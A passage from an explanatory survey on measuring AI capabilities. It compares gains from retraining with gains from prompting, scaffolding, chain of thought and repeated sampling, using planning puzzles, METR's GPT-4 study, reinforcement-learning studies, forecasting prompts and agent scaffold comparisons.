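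Pushkin and Abbé fixed most of these failures with a different scaffold. When the sampled answers disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, and the scaffold votes on the move these sequences share. GPT-5.2's success rate with 15 checkers per side rose from 0% to 100%, and o4-mini's with 13 rose from 0% to 76%. Writing several moves ahead can expose a mistake that isn't visible in a single move. The difficult moves differed between models, so combining models might also help.

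### The same puzzles in 2026

Newer models solve more of these puzzles without a scaffold. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini alone solved 73% of Tower of Hanoi problems of increasing size, and an agent scaffold raised this to 91%. The paper disputes earlier reports that language models cannot solve the puzzle with more than 6 disks.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen et al., 2026) tested six reasoning models on nine puzzles, each divided into levels of difficulty. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the Apple study also tested, and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. On River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable at the levels where the others frequently failed. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro got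 furthest on Checker Jumping, but every model failed by the top levels.

Utsho and colleagues interpret the sudden drops as a sign that the models rely on brittle heuristics, because they expect the accuracy of a model that follows an algorithm to decline gradually. But occasional errors would also lower accuracy as puzzles get longer, as with taller towers in Blocksworld. The decline would be steep in the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets one move in 500 wrong would solve 88% of problems with 6 disks and 13% with 10. Utsho and colleagues also used one fixed prompt per puzzle and no tools, so their results don't measure how much a scaffold could add.

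Models might also solve small puzzles by reciting memorized solutions. To rule this out, *A model of errors in transformers* gave the disks random labels and asked for the opening moves of a 10-disk problem, with an explicit rule for which disk to move each time. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves grew. The model didn't need to find a strategy and couldn't recite a familiar list, but it still had to write all the moves in one answer.

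## The same tests repeated as models were retrained

Newer models solve larger puzzles without a scaffold, which suggests that retraining can remove limits that prompting left in place. To measure this, testers hold the test fixed, change the model version, and compare the gain with what better prompts or scaffolds added to a single version. Write $S(m, e)$ for the score of model version $m$ under elicitation method $e$. With an old version $m_1$, a new version $m_2$, a plain method $e_0$ and a better one $e_1$, the two quantities to compare are

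$$\underbrace{S(m_2, e_0) - S(m_1, e_0)}_{\text{gain from retraining}} \quad\text{and}\quad \underbrace{S(m_1, e_1) - S(m_1, e_0)}_{\text{gain from elicitation}}.$$

The comparison best isolates the effect of post-training when both versions share a *base model*, the model as it stands after pretraining. Otherwise the new version may also be larger or have been trained on more text, and any gain may be partly due to those differences. Old test problems can also leak into new training data, so new problems are better.

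### Post-training and scaffolding on GPT-4

In March 2024, METR (formerly ARC Evals) published an early and unusually clean comparison of the raw GPT-4 base model with the versions OpenAI released in March and June 2023. METR ran all three in the same simple scaffold, which let them run commands and Python code. The 195 tasks included repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering research questions.

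METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in stages. It switched to OpenAI's tool-calling format and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. Finally, it trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step.

OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's additions together raised it from 30% to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. A score of 30% leaves plenty of room to improve, and the agents had enough tokens, since their scores leveled off before the limit of 500,000 per task. Two public scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

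METR says these figures could be too high. It included some groups of tasks only if an agent using the newer GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in the group, which favors tasks on which agents of that period differed. It also worked on prompts for the base model for only a day or two, so the base model's 5% is probably an underestimate.

There are also reasons to expect a larger elicitation gap. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, and it did not try some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning on human demonstrations. Dangerous tasks may also be less similar to what OpenAI had already trained the model to do, which would leave more room for easy improvements.

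The base model was weakly prompted, which matters most for interpreting the result. If a better prompt had raised its score to 15%, ten of the 25 points that METR credited to post-training could have been gained by prompting alone. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that METR's scaffolding added little to a well-trained model than that the base model lacked the ability.

### Planning problems from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

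The record for planning is longer, going back to the failures of chain-of-thought prompts on Blocksworld in 2023. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared several generations of models on one test, and they added newer models in a 2026 revision. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the International Planning Competition, a contest for conventional planning programs. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench.

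Each model had one attempt per problem, without tools. The prompt contained the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes to avoid. Corrêa and colleagues also made an obfuscated version of every problem by replacing all the names with random strings. A program checked the plans.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names, out of 360 | Solved with random names, out of 360 |
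|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

The conventional planner had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core, and the language models used far more computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total also combines results that varied widely by domain. The model solved all 45 problems in a domain about collecting spanners, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 in a domain about coordinating planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

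The largest jump came with reasoning models, which include DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and the Gemini models but not GPT-4.1. Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning probably caused GPT-5's improvement, though GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 may differ in other ways too.

These tests used one fixed prompt, so they measured the gain from new versions but not the elicitation gap of any version. GPT-4.1 might have done better with a prompt that demonstrated search, since such a prompt had more than doubled GPT-4's score on small Blocksworld problems. But the problems in these tests were much longer, and GPT-4.1's score would have had to rise from 6% to 57% to match GPT-5's.

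In its reasoning on Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table first, as in the general algorithm that experimenters had written into GPT-4's prompt in 2024. Gemini did this without a demonstration, so putting the algorithm in the prompt would probably help much less now than it did then.

Obfuscation does not entirely rule out memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized four of the eight disguised domains, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, from the structure of the rules alone. But recognition does not appear to be the main reason for its high score, because the disguise hurt its performance no more in the other four domains. It solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in those it did not.

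### A planning scaffold on successive models

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* varies the model and the scaffold. In its scaffold, the model translates a problem from ordinary language into PDDL and repairs the translation using specialized prompts. A conventional planner then finds the plan, and the model translates it back into ordinary language.

On four PlanBench domains, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 74.7% alone and 89.7% with the scaffold. Its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged about 97% alone, which was so close to the ceiling that the scaffold changed the score by only 0.1 points. Without the scaffold, the new version scored about 23 points higher than the old one, a larger gain than the 15 points the scaffold had added to the old version.

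The scaffold raised GPT-5-mini's score by 15 points and GPT-5.4's average from 28% to 97.5%. Without the scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored surprisingly far below GPT-5-mini, which averaged 76.6%. The paper does not report the models' reasoning effort. If GPT-5.4 ran with little or no reasoning, more reasoning might have closed much of the gap without a scaffold.

Retraining can also make a scaffold useful. In a planning domain about making sandwiches for children with allergies, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini both scored zero without the scaffold. With it, GPT-4o still scored zero, while GPT-5-mini reached 34%. The scaffold gives the model's translation of the problem to a conventional planner, so it adds nothing until the model can write a correct translation.

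The same dependence can lower performance when the model is better at planning than at translating. On Sokoban problems with long corridors, the scaffold lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 78% to 20% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68%, though it raised GPT-5's from 34% to 40%.

A score can also stay low because of how the test is graded. On a trip-planning test, GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% alone and 3.3% with the scaffold. The answer key counts a travel day as a day spent in both cities, but the paper's manual inspection found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only toward the city of departure. GPT-5.4 may have done the same, in which case neither score measures its ability to plan a trip.

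Small differences in this study are unreliable because GPT-5-mini graded the plans. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, scores varied by up to 12 points. The PlanBench gains for GPT-5.4 are too large for this variation to explain.

### Sampling the base model many times

A higher score after retraining does not show that the model gained a new ability. If the old version could already solve a problem once in fifty attempts, training may only have made it succeed more often. Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning in which a program checks their final answers. To see what this training adds, researchers can give the base model hundreds of attempts at the same problems.

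In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the same mathematics, programming and visual reasoning tests as models were retrained. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on those problems and 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
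|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training more than quadrupled the single-attempt score on the training problems but slightly reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. On a 2024 set of 30 competition problems, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 within the sampling budget, and its base model solved the same 19 plus four more.

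Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain its results. The pattern was the same on programming tasks, where correct answers are hard to guess. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, *distillation*, in which a model trains on worked answers from a stronger one, increased the number of problems the model could solve.

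The usual training method explains much of this. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, each with a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training makes an answer more or less likely in proportion to its *advantage*,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every answer is wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. With groups of eight, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time produces at least one success in about 34% of groups. At a success rate of 0.1%, that falls to 0.8%.

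Training can also make a model lose correct solutions that it sampled only rarely. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the model may commit to a wrong approach before it has sampled the correct one.

### Gains that were available without training

Some later experiments show how much of the gain a tester could have gotten from the original model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The original model failed them when it always chose the most likely next token, but it solved all 29 within 64 random samples.

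The token limit can have a similar effect. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with the reasoning models they were trained from. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from whether the model finished its answer within the limit. On a set of problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the original models scored 44% and the trained ones 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the original models reached 80%. Problems that the original models had failed in all eight attempts accounted for at most 2.1 points of any gain.

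A tester who compares two versions under a tight limit could therefore mistake shorter answers for new ability. The remaining gain was mostly in reliability, as the trained models were right more often when they finished.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and raised its score on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright". Forcing the untrained model to begin with that one word raised its score to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training.

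They recovered 90.5% of the gain by letting the trained model choose the next token wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed, which was about 4% of the time. Simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not have the same effect. The untrained model could write nearly all of a good solution but needed help at a few decision points, and nobody writing a fixed prompt can know in advance where those will be.

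### Training that reached new problems

Other experiments found that training did add capabilities, mostly with different training methods or on unfamiliar tasks. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots by the colored patterns on their tapes. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could not solve any puzzles of one type, even with 128 attempts. Ordinary training that rewarded only fully correct programs failed, as the formula for the advantage predicts.

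Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and afterwards switched back to rewarding only complete success. For about 450 steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose abruptly, and it eventually solved all the test puzzles of that type.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that training can create new abilities just by making individual steps more reliable. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes a five-step problem about 0.24% of the time ($0.3^5$). At 70% per step, that rises to 17%. They trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that the original models never solved in 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight.

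Their example shows how much the result depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt will fail 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, but it has a 91% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Such a model would probably count as already able to solve the problem under the standard of Yue and colleagues, who used up to 1,024 attempts on some tests, but it would not under the standard of Wang and colleagues.

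Some results are harder to attribute to too few samples. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained a model on a number game similar to the Game of 24, after removing every problem whose solution followed a certain pattern. The model still learned to use the pattern, though the base model had very rarely applied it to the right problems, even with 512 times as many samples as in training.

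An experiment with small models trained from scratch helps reconcile these findings. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range raised single-attempt scores there, but not the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised the share of harder problems solved within 128 attempts by up to 42 points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were far too hard.

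This fits the mathematics results, since pretraining data cover school and competition mathematics heavily. It also fits the results of Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), who studied five models on mathematics in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average score with 256 attempts by 0.5 points. When they added a stronger model's worked solutions to a few problems near or just beyond the model's limit and then trained on a suitable range of difficulty, the score rose by 9.8 points.

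### Added or drawn out

The evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning on familiar mathematics and programming mostly draws out what the base model can already do. Training can add more when the model sometimes succeeds on harder problems, or when it has partial credit or worked solutions to learn from. But most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and frontier developers may train for much longer and on more varied tasks.

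None of the heavy-sampling experiments covered the planning problems on which GPT-5 and Gemini improved so much. Corrêa and colleagues gave each model one attempt, so their results don't show how often GPT-4.1 would have succeeded with thousands. For long plans, the extra attempts may make little practical difference. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from an error, it completes a 200-step plan about once in 28,500 attempts. So even if the base model could already apply every rule and find every useful move, no realistic number of samples would have produced the plan. At 99.5% per step, a model succeeds 37% of the time.

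For shorter plans, repeated sampling with a plan checker can pick out a rare success without retraining. Heavy sampling can also help predict what training will change, since *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that a model learns a new action after enough groups of attempts in which that action succeeded. Researchers can calculate the required number of groups before training starts.

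## Surveys of chain of thought across many kinds of task

Research on chain of thought concentrates on mathematics, programming and puzzles, where writing out steps has an obvious use. Surveys that also cover common sense, reading and factual knowledge show that most of the gains do not extend to those tasks. Chain of thought lowers the score on a few tasks, so a tester who always uses it will underestimate the model's ability on them.

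### Gains by type of task

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 110 that compared a chain-of-thought prompt with a direct-answer prompt on the same model and dataset, which gave them 1,218 comparisons. If a paper tried several prompts of either kind, they used the best one.

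Chain of thought raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a program could solve, such as sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, it raised the average score from 56.1 to 56.8.

Published results are probably biased toward gains, because researchers seldom write up a prompt that had no effect. That bias would inflate all these averages, so the true gain outside mathematics and logic may be even smaller than 0.7 points. Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests, which avoid this bias. They tested 14 models on 20 datasets, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but no reasoning models. They checked that the direct-answer prompts worked and found that the answers began within the first 60 characters.

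| Type of task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| "Soft" reasoning, such as murder mysteries | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

A ceiling effect does not explain the small gains, since scores on soft reasoning had more than 40 points of room.

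But the averages hide large effects on single datasets. In one dataset, the model reads stories and has to assign people to jobs. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to reason step by step lowered its score from 66.8% to 65.2%. When the prompts contained one solved example, reasoning raised its score from 63.6% to 89.2%. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 6 points from reasoning without the example and gained nearly 36 with it. Sprague and colleagues treat this dataset as an exception, because its final step is hard to follow from an instruction and clearer in an example. Llama's elicitation gap on this task was therefore at least 22 points. Reasoning also doesn't always help on symbolic tasks, as the early prompts on Blocksworld showed.

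### Questions with an equals sign

MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of subjects, from elementary mathematics to medical genetics. Sprague and colleagues divided its questions by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. They found this feature by training a classifier to predict when chain of thought helps, and the classifier was no more accurate than the equals sign alone.

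About 10% of the questions had an equals sign when GPT-4o answered them. Chain of thought raised its overall score by 4.2 points, and 2.4 of those points came from these questions. The gain was therefore about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and 2 points on the rest.

The paper's headline figure, that such questions account for as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU, is near the top of the range. Across models, the share ranged from 10% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62%. On MMLU Pro, which is harder and has an equals sign in about 40% of its questions, the median was 89%. The claim that chain of thought helps only on the mathematical part is therefore too strong for MMLU but close to right for MMLU Pro.

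MMLU and MMLU Pro both count as "knowledge" in the table above, so some of the 4.2-point gain in that category comes from better calculation. Outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning, 59 of 182 model-dataset pairs showed a statistically significant gain, and 26 of those 59 were on these two benchmarks.

The equals sign is less useful for predicting a gain in advance, because it often appears only in the model's written reasoning. A tester therefore has to run the chain of thought before sorting the questions. For questions without an equals sign, Sprague and colleagues found nothing that indicated when reasoning would help.

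### Planning a solution and carrying it out

To find out which part of the work benefits, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from executing it. The model first translated each problem into a formal plan, which was a Python program for mathematics and a set of logical formulas for logic. It then gave the answer immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or handed the plan to a program that computed the answer. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

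| Method | School mathematics | Same problems, larger numbers | Deduction problems (ContextHub) | Logic problems (FOLIO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8% | 12.3% | 44.3% | 64.0% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 39.3% | 17.4% | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Plan, then chain of thought | 92.0% | 51.5% | 63.2% | 70.4% |
| Chain of thought alone | 94.2% | 52.2% | 59.2% | 70.4% |
| Plan, then a program | 90.5% | 70.4% | 90.7% | 62.6% |

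In school mathematics, chain of thought added 61 points, and writing the plan accounted for fewer than 7 of them. Nearly all the benefit came from carrying out the calculation, which is where extra sequential steps should matter according to theory. The deduction problems fit this account less well, since writing the plan alone added 12 points and ordinary chain of thought added 15.

When a program can do the calculation, chain of thought can be far from the best method. Running the plan as code scored 18 points higher than chain of thought on the problems with larger numbers and more than 31 points higher on the deduction problems. It did worse on FOLIO, where a quarter of the model's formulas failed to run and the testers used random guesses instead.

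### Tasks on which deliberation also harms people

People perform some tasks worse when they put their thinking into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) adapted six such tasks from psychology to test whether chain of thought lowers a model's score, and found large drops on three of them.

One task was learning an artificial grammar. The model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules, then judges whether a new string follows them. Half of the new strings break the rules by a single letter. People can often judge such strings correctly without being able to state the rules. GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 64.4% with chain of thought, while guessing scores 50%. Claude 3 Opus lost 8 points with chain of thought, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score hardly changed.

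The largest drop in the study, 36.3 points, also comes from this task, but it compares two models. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7% on 440 of the problems, and GPT-4o scored 94.0% on the same problems with direct answers. Liu and colleagues could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so they used GPT-4o as the baseline without reasoning. The 36.3 points therefore include the effect of any other difference between the models. GPT-4o's own drop of 23.1 points is a cleaner measurement.

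In the face-recognition task, the model sees a face and has to pick out the same person from five pictures. All the people fit the same description, down to hair length and eye color, so words are little help in telling them apart. Chain of thought lowered GPT-4o's score from 64.0% to 51.2% and Claude 3 Opus's from 44.0% to 29.6%. All six models scored lower with chain of thought, though one drop was small enough to be due to chance.

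In the third task, the model had to learn which of two classes each of ten vehicles belongs to, going through the list repeatedly and getting feedback after every guess. One feature predicts the class for eight of the ten, while the license plate identifies each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when it answered directly and 12.5 with chain of thought. With chain of thought it often never finished, because it kept applying the rule that works for eight vehicles. An explicit instruction to match license plates removed the disadvantage, so the problem was the model's default approach rather than written reasoning itself.

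### Where the human analogy failed

On the other three tasks, models did not share the human weakness. People become worse at spotting a contradiction between two statements after they try to explain how both could be true. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements. Liu and colleagues suggest the difference arises because models have seen a great deal of formal logic in training, while the people in the original study had no such expertise. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which did best without reasoning, lost about 4 to 8 points on the two larger sets when they reasoned.

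Another task shows two cups of different sizes and asks how much water one of them must hold for both to spill at the same angle. People do better when they imagine tilting the cups than when they reason in words. Models presumably have no such physical intuition for verbal reasoning to disrupt. Their scores on these four-option questions stayed between 31% and 42% under both prompts.

The last task was to choose the best of four apartments from a long list of their features. Deliberating makes people worse at this, probably because they cannot remember all the features, but a model can reread the list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points from chain of thought. Llama 3.1 70B fell as low as 5%, though largely because it often failed to return an answer after reasoning.

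Liu and colleagues tested whether psychology had led them to unusual tasks. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues' data, and none had an average drop in performance as large as in their own 50. This test overstates the certainty of the result, because the 50 comparisons come from only six tasks and are not independent. Still, the drops in the first three tasks are large and appear in several models, so on such tasks asking for a direct answer is a better elicitation method than chain of thought.

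### Longer reasoning in reasoning models

Testers often cannot compare a reasoning model's performance with and without reasoning, so they vary how much it reasons. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this in two ways in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In the controlled version, they requested different reasoning budgets. In the natural version, they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length.

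In one of their tasks, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements full of numbers, and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4's accuracy was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the distractions were snippets of Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled version. OpenAI's o3 was more stable with the numerical distractions and improved with more reasoning on the Python ones.

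When a question contained five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. This happened only in the natural version, where the model chose how long to reason, so it can't establish that length caused the errors. A model that is already confused may write more. On logic-grid puzzles, most models also did worse on their longer answers, but several did better when given a larger reasoning budget. The controlled results for Claude Opus 4 are stronger evidence that extra reasoning can harm performance.

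Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to find failures, and they saw no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. In a task about predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led models to rely on misleading features, but adding a few solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this.

Research in 2026 found similarly mixed effects. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, then declines after a certain point. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with failure on questions about what other people believe or intend, and that limiting reasoning tokens reduced the problem. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped on questions that depend on social context but hurt on some trick questions where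 the first intuition was right.

*SyntaxBench* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it switches reasoning on and off in the same model. On tasks about the individual characters in a string, Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning when it had one solved example, and reasoning made it worse at recognizing palindromes. Reasoning barely changed Gemma 4 31B's scores on four of the tasks, but those scores were already close to the maximum.

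### A detailed prompt on newer models

A prompt that helps one model may not help its successor. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) tested three prompts on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The most elaborate prompt told the model it was "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and must not use common sense or outside knowledge.

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
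|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86% | 88% | 94.00% |
| "Let's think step-by-step" | 91% | 93% | 96.36% |
| Detailed rules | 93% | 97% | 94.00% |

Khan calls this pattern the "Prompting Inversion" and argues that rules which protect a weaker model from mistakes make a stronger one too literal. For example, GPT-5 took "two times older" to mean three times the age. GPT-5 scored lower with the rules than with the step-by-step prompt, but exactly the same as with the question alone.

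The evidence for a reversal is weak. The rules' advantage on GPT-4o is four problems out of 100, with one run per problem, which could easily be chance. The gap on GPT-5, 79 errors against 48, is harder to attribute to chance. But Khan lists the model as a preview version dated October 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so it is unclear which model produced the results.

The scoring may also have affected the comparison. If a response did not mark its final answer, Khan's program took the last number in it, so "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" would be scored as 40. Only the detailed rules required a marked answer. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found more generally, in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, that small changes in the prompt or the scoring method can produce very different results from the same model.

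Khan's baseline also included reasoning. Sprague and colleagues forced the same version of GPT-4o mini to answer GSM8K problems immediately, and it scored 32.8%. When Khan gave it only the question, it scored 86%, almost certainly because it wrote out its working without being asked. Chain of thought adds about 60 points on this benchmark compared with a true direct answer, but an instruction to use it adds about 5 compared with the model's default behavior. A small gain from a chain-of-thought prompt can therefore mean that the model was already reasoning.

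### Forecasting questions

Forecasting is a useful case outside puzzles, because it has no fixed procedure and the answers did not exist when the models were trained. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four non-reasoning models from 2024 a hundred yes-or-no questions about events that December. They compared a plain request for a probability with 37 other prompts, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, lists of pros and cons, historical base rates and so on. They measured accuracy by the Brier score,

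$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227.

In the main analysis, no prompt improved on the plain one by a statistically significant amount. Chain of thought lowered the Brier score by 0.011. The best prompt, which asked how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases, lowered it by 0.014. This reduction was significant on its own, but not after correction for 37 comparisons. A simpler analysis found small but significant gains for this prompt and two others.

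Two prompts made the forecasts clearly worse. One asked for Bayesian reasoning (updating a starting probability as evidence comes in) and raised the Brier score by 0.030. The other told the model to propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one, and raised the score by 0.033. Both made the forecasts more extreme. With the Bayesian prompt, the average forecast was 19.9 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt. Chain of thought also made forecasts more extreme but not less accurate, so overconfidence is probably not the whole explanation.

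A second study added o1 and o1-mini and tested 18 longer prompts. Some combined the most promising prompts from the first study, some came from earlier research, and some came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt-writing tools. After Schoenegger and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, none of the prompts helped significantly in either analysis. In the main analysis, a prompt written by expert human forecasters made the results worse.

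Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering alone is unlikely to improve forecasting much. This is probably because the models lacked information. For example, they had to predict whether it would be warmer at a weather station in France in a week's time, with nothing to go on but the question. A scaffold with a search tool could provide a weather report, which rewording the question cannot do.

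## Comparisons of agent scaffolds with the model held fixed

Scaffolds can supply missing information, which is a reason to expect them to raise scores more than prompting does. METR's improvements to its GPT-4 scaffold added only eight points, which could have been chance. Researchers have since compared scaffolds many times on the same model and tasks. Some comparisons found almost no difference in the share of tasks solved, and others found gaps of more than 20 points.

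### Commercial scaffolds and METR's own

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, so skeptics suspected that METR was underestimating the models by testing them with general-purpose scaffolds.

In February 2026, METR reported two comparisons of agent scaffolds. With Claude Opus 4.5, it compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple agent loop. With GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe, a more elaborate scaffold. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

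Claude Code had a longer time horizon than METR's scaffold in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, which is about what a coin flip would give. Codex had a longer one in 14.5%. A *bootstrap sample* imitates a repeat of the experiment on different tasks, to show how much the ranking depends on the choice of tasks. A program randomly draws as many tasks as the original test had, allowing duplicates, and recalculates both scaffolds' time horizons. METR's scaffold led Codex with GPT-5 in about 85% of samples, short of the 97.5% that a standard significance test would require.

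These percentages show the direction of a difference, not its size. Two scaffolds that perform identically would give a figure near 50%, but so might a very noisy comparison of two different ones, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate gain from Claude Code. METR ruled out a token shortage as the main explanation, because raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

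Both products are designed for use with a person checking the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, even though there was no user. METR thinks small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could moderately improve their performance.

### Changing the scaffold and running it again

An agent rarely solves exactly the same tasks on two runs, even when nothing about it changes. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) used this variation as a baseline for comparing scaffolds. They tested seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-Bench Verified. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. Claude Code and OpenCode add long instructions, tools for reading and editing files, and automatic shortening of old history.

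On the 45 hardest tasks, which annotators expected to take a person more than an hour, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. A scaffold with particular strengths should succeed on the same tasks again. For two Qwen models, Liu and Han found 12 cases in which a pair of scaffolds had different outcomes on a task in both runs. In five of them, the same scaffold succeeded both times. In the other seven, the scaffold that succeeded in the first run failed in the second.

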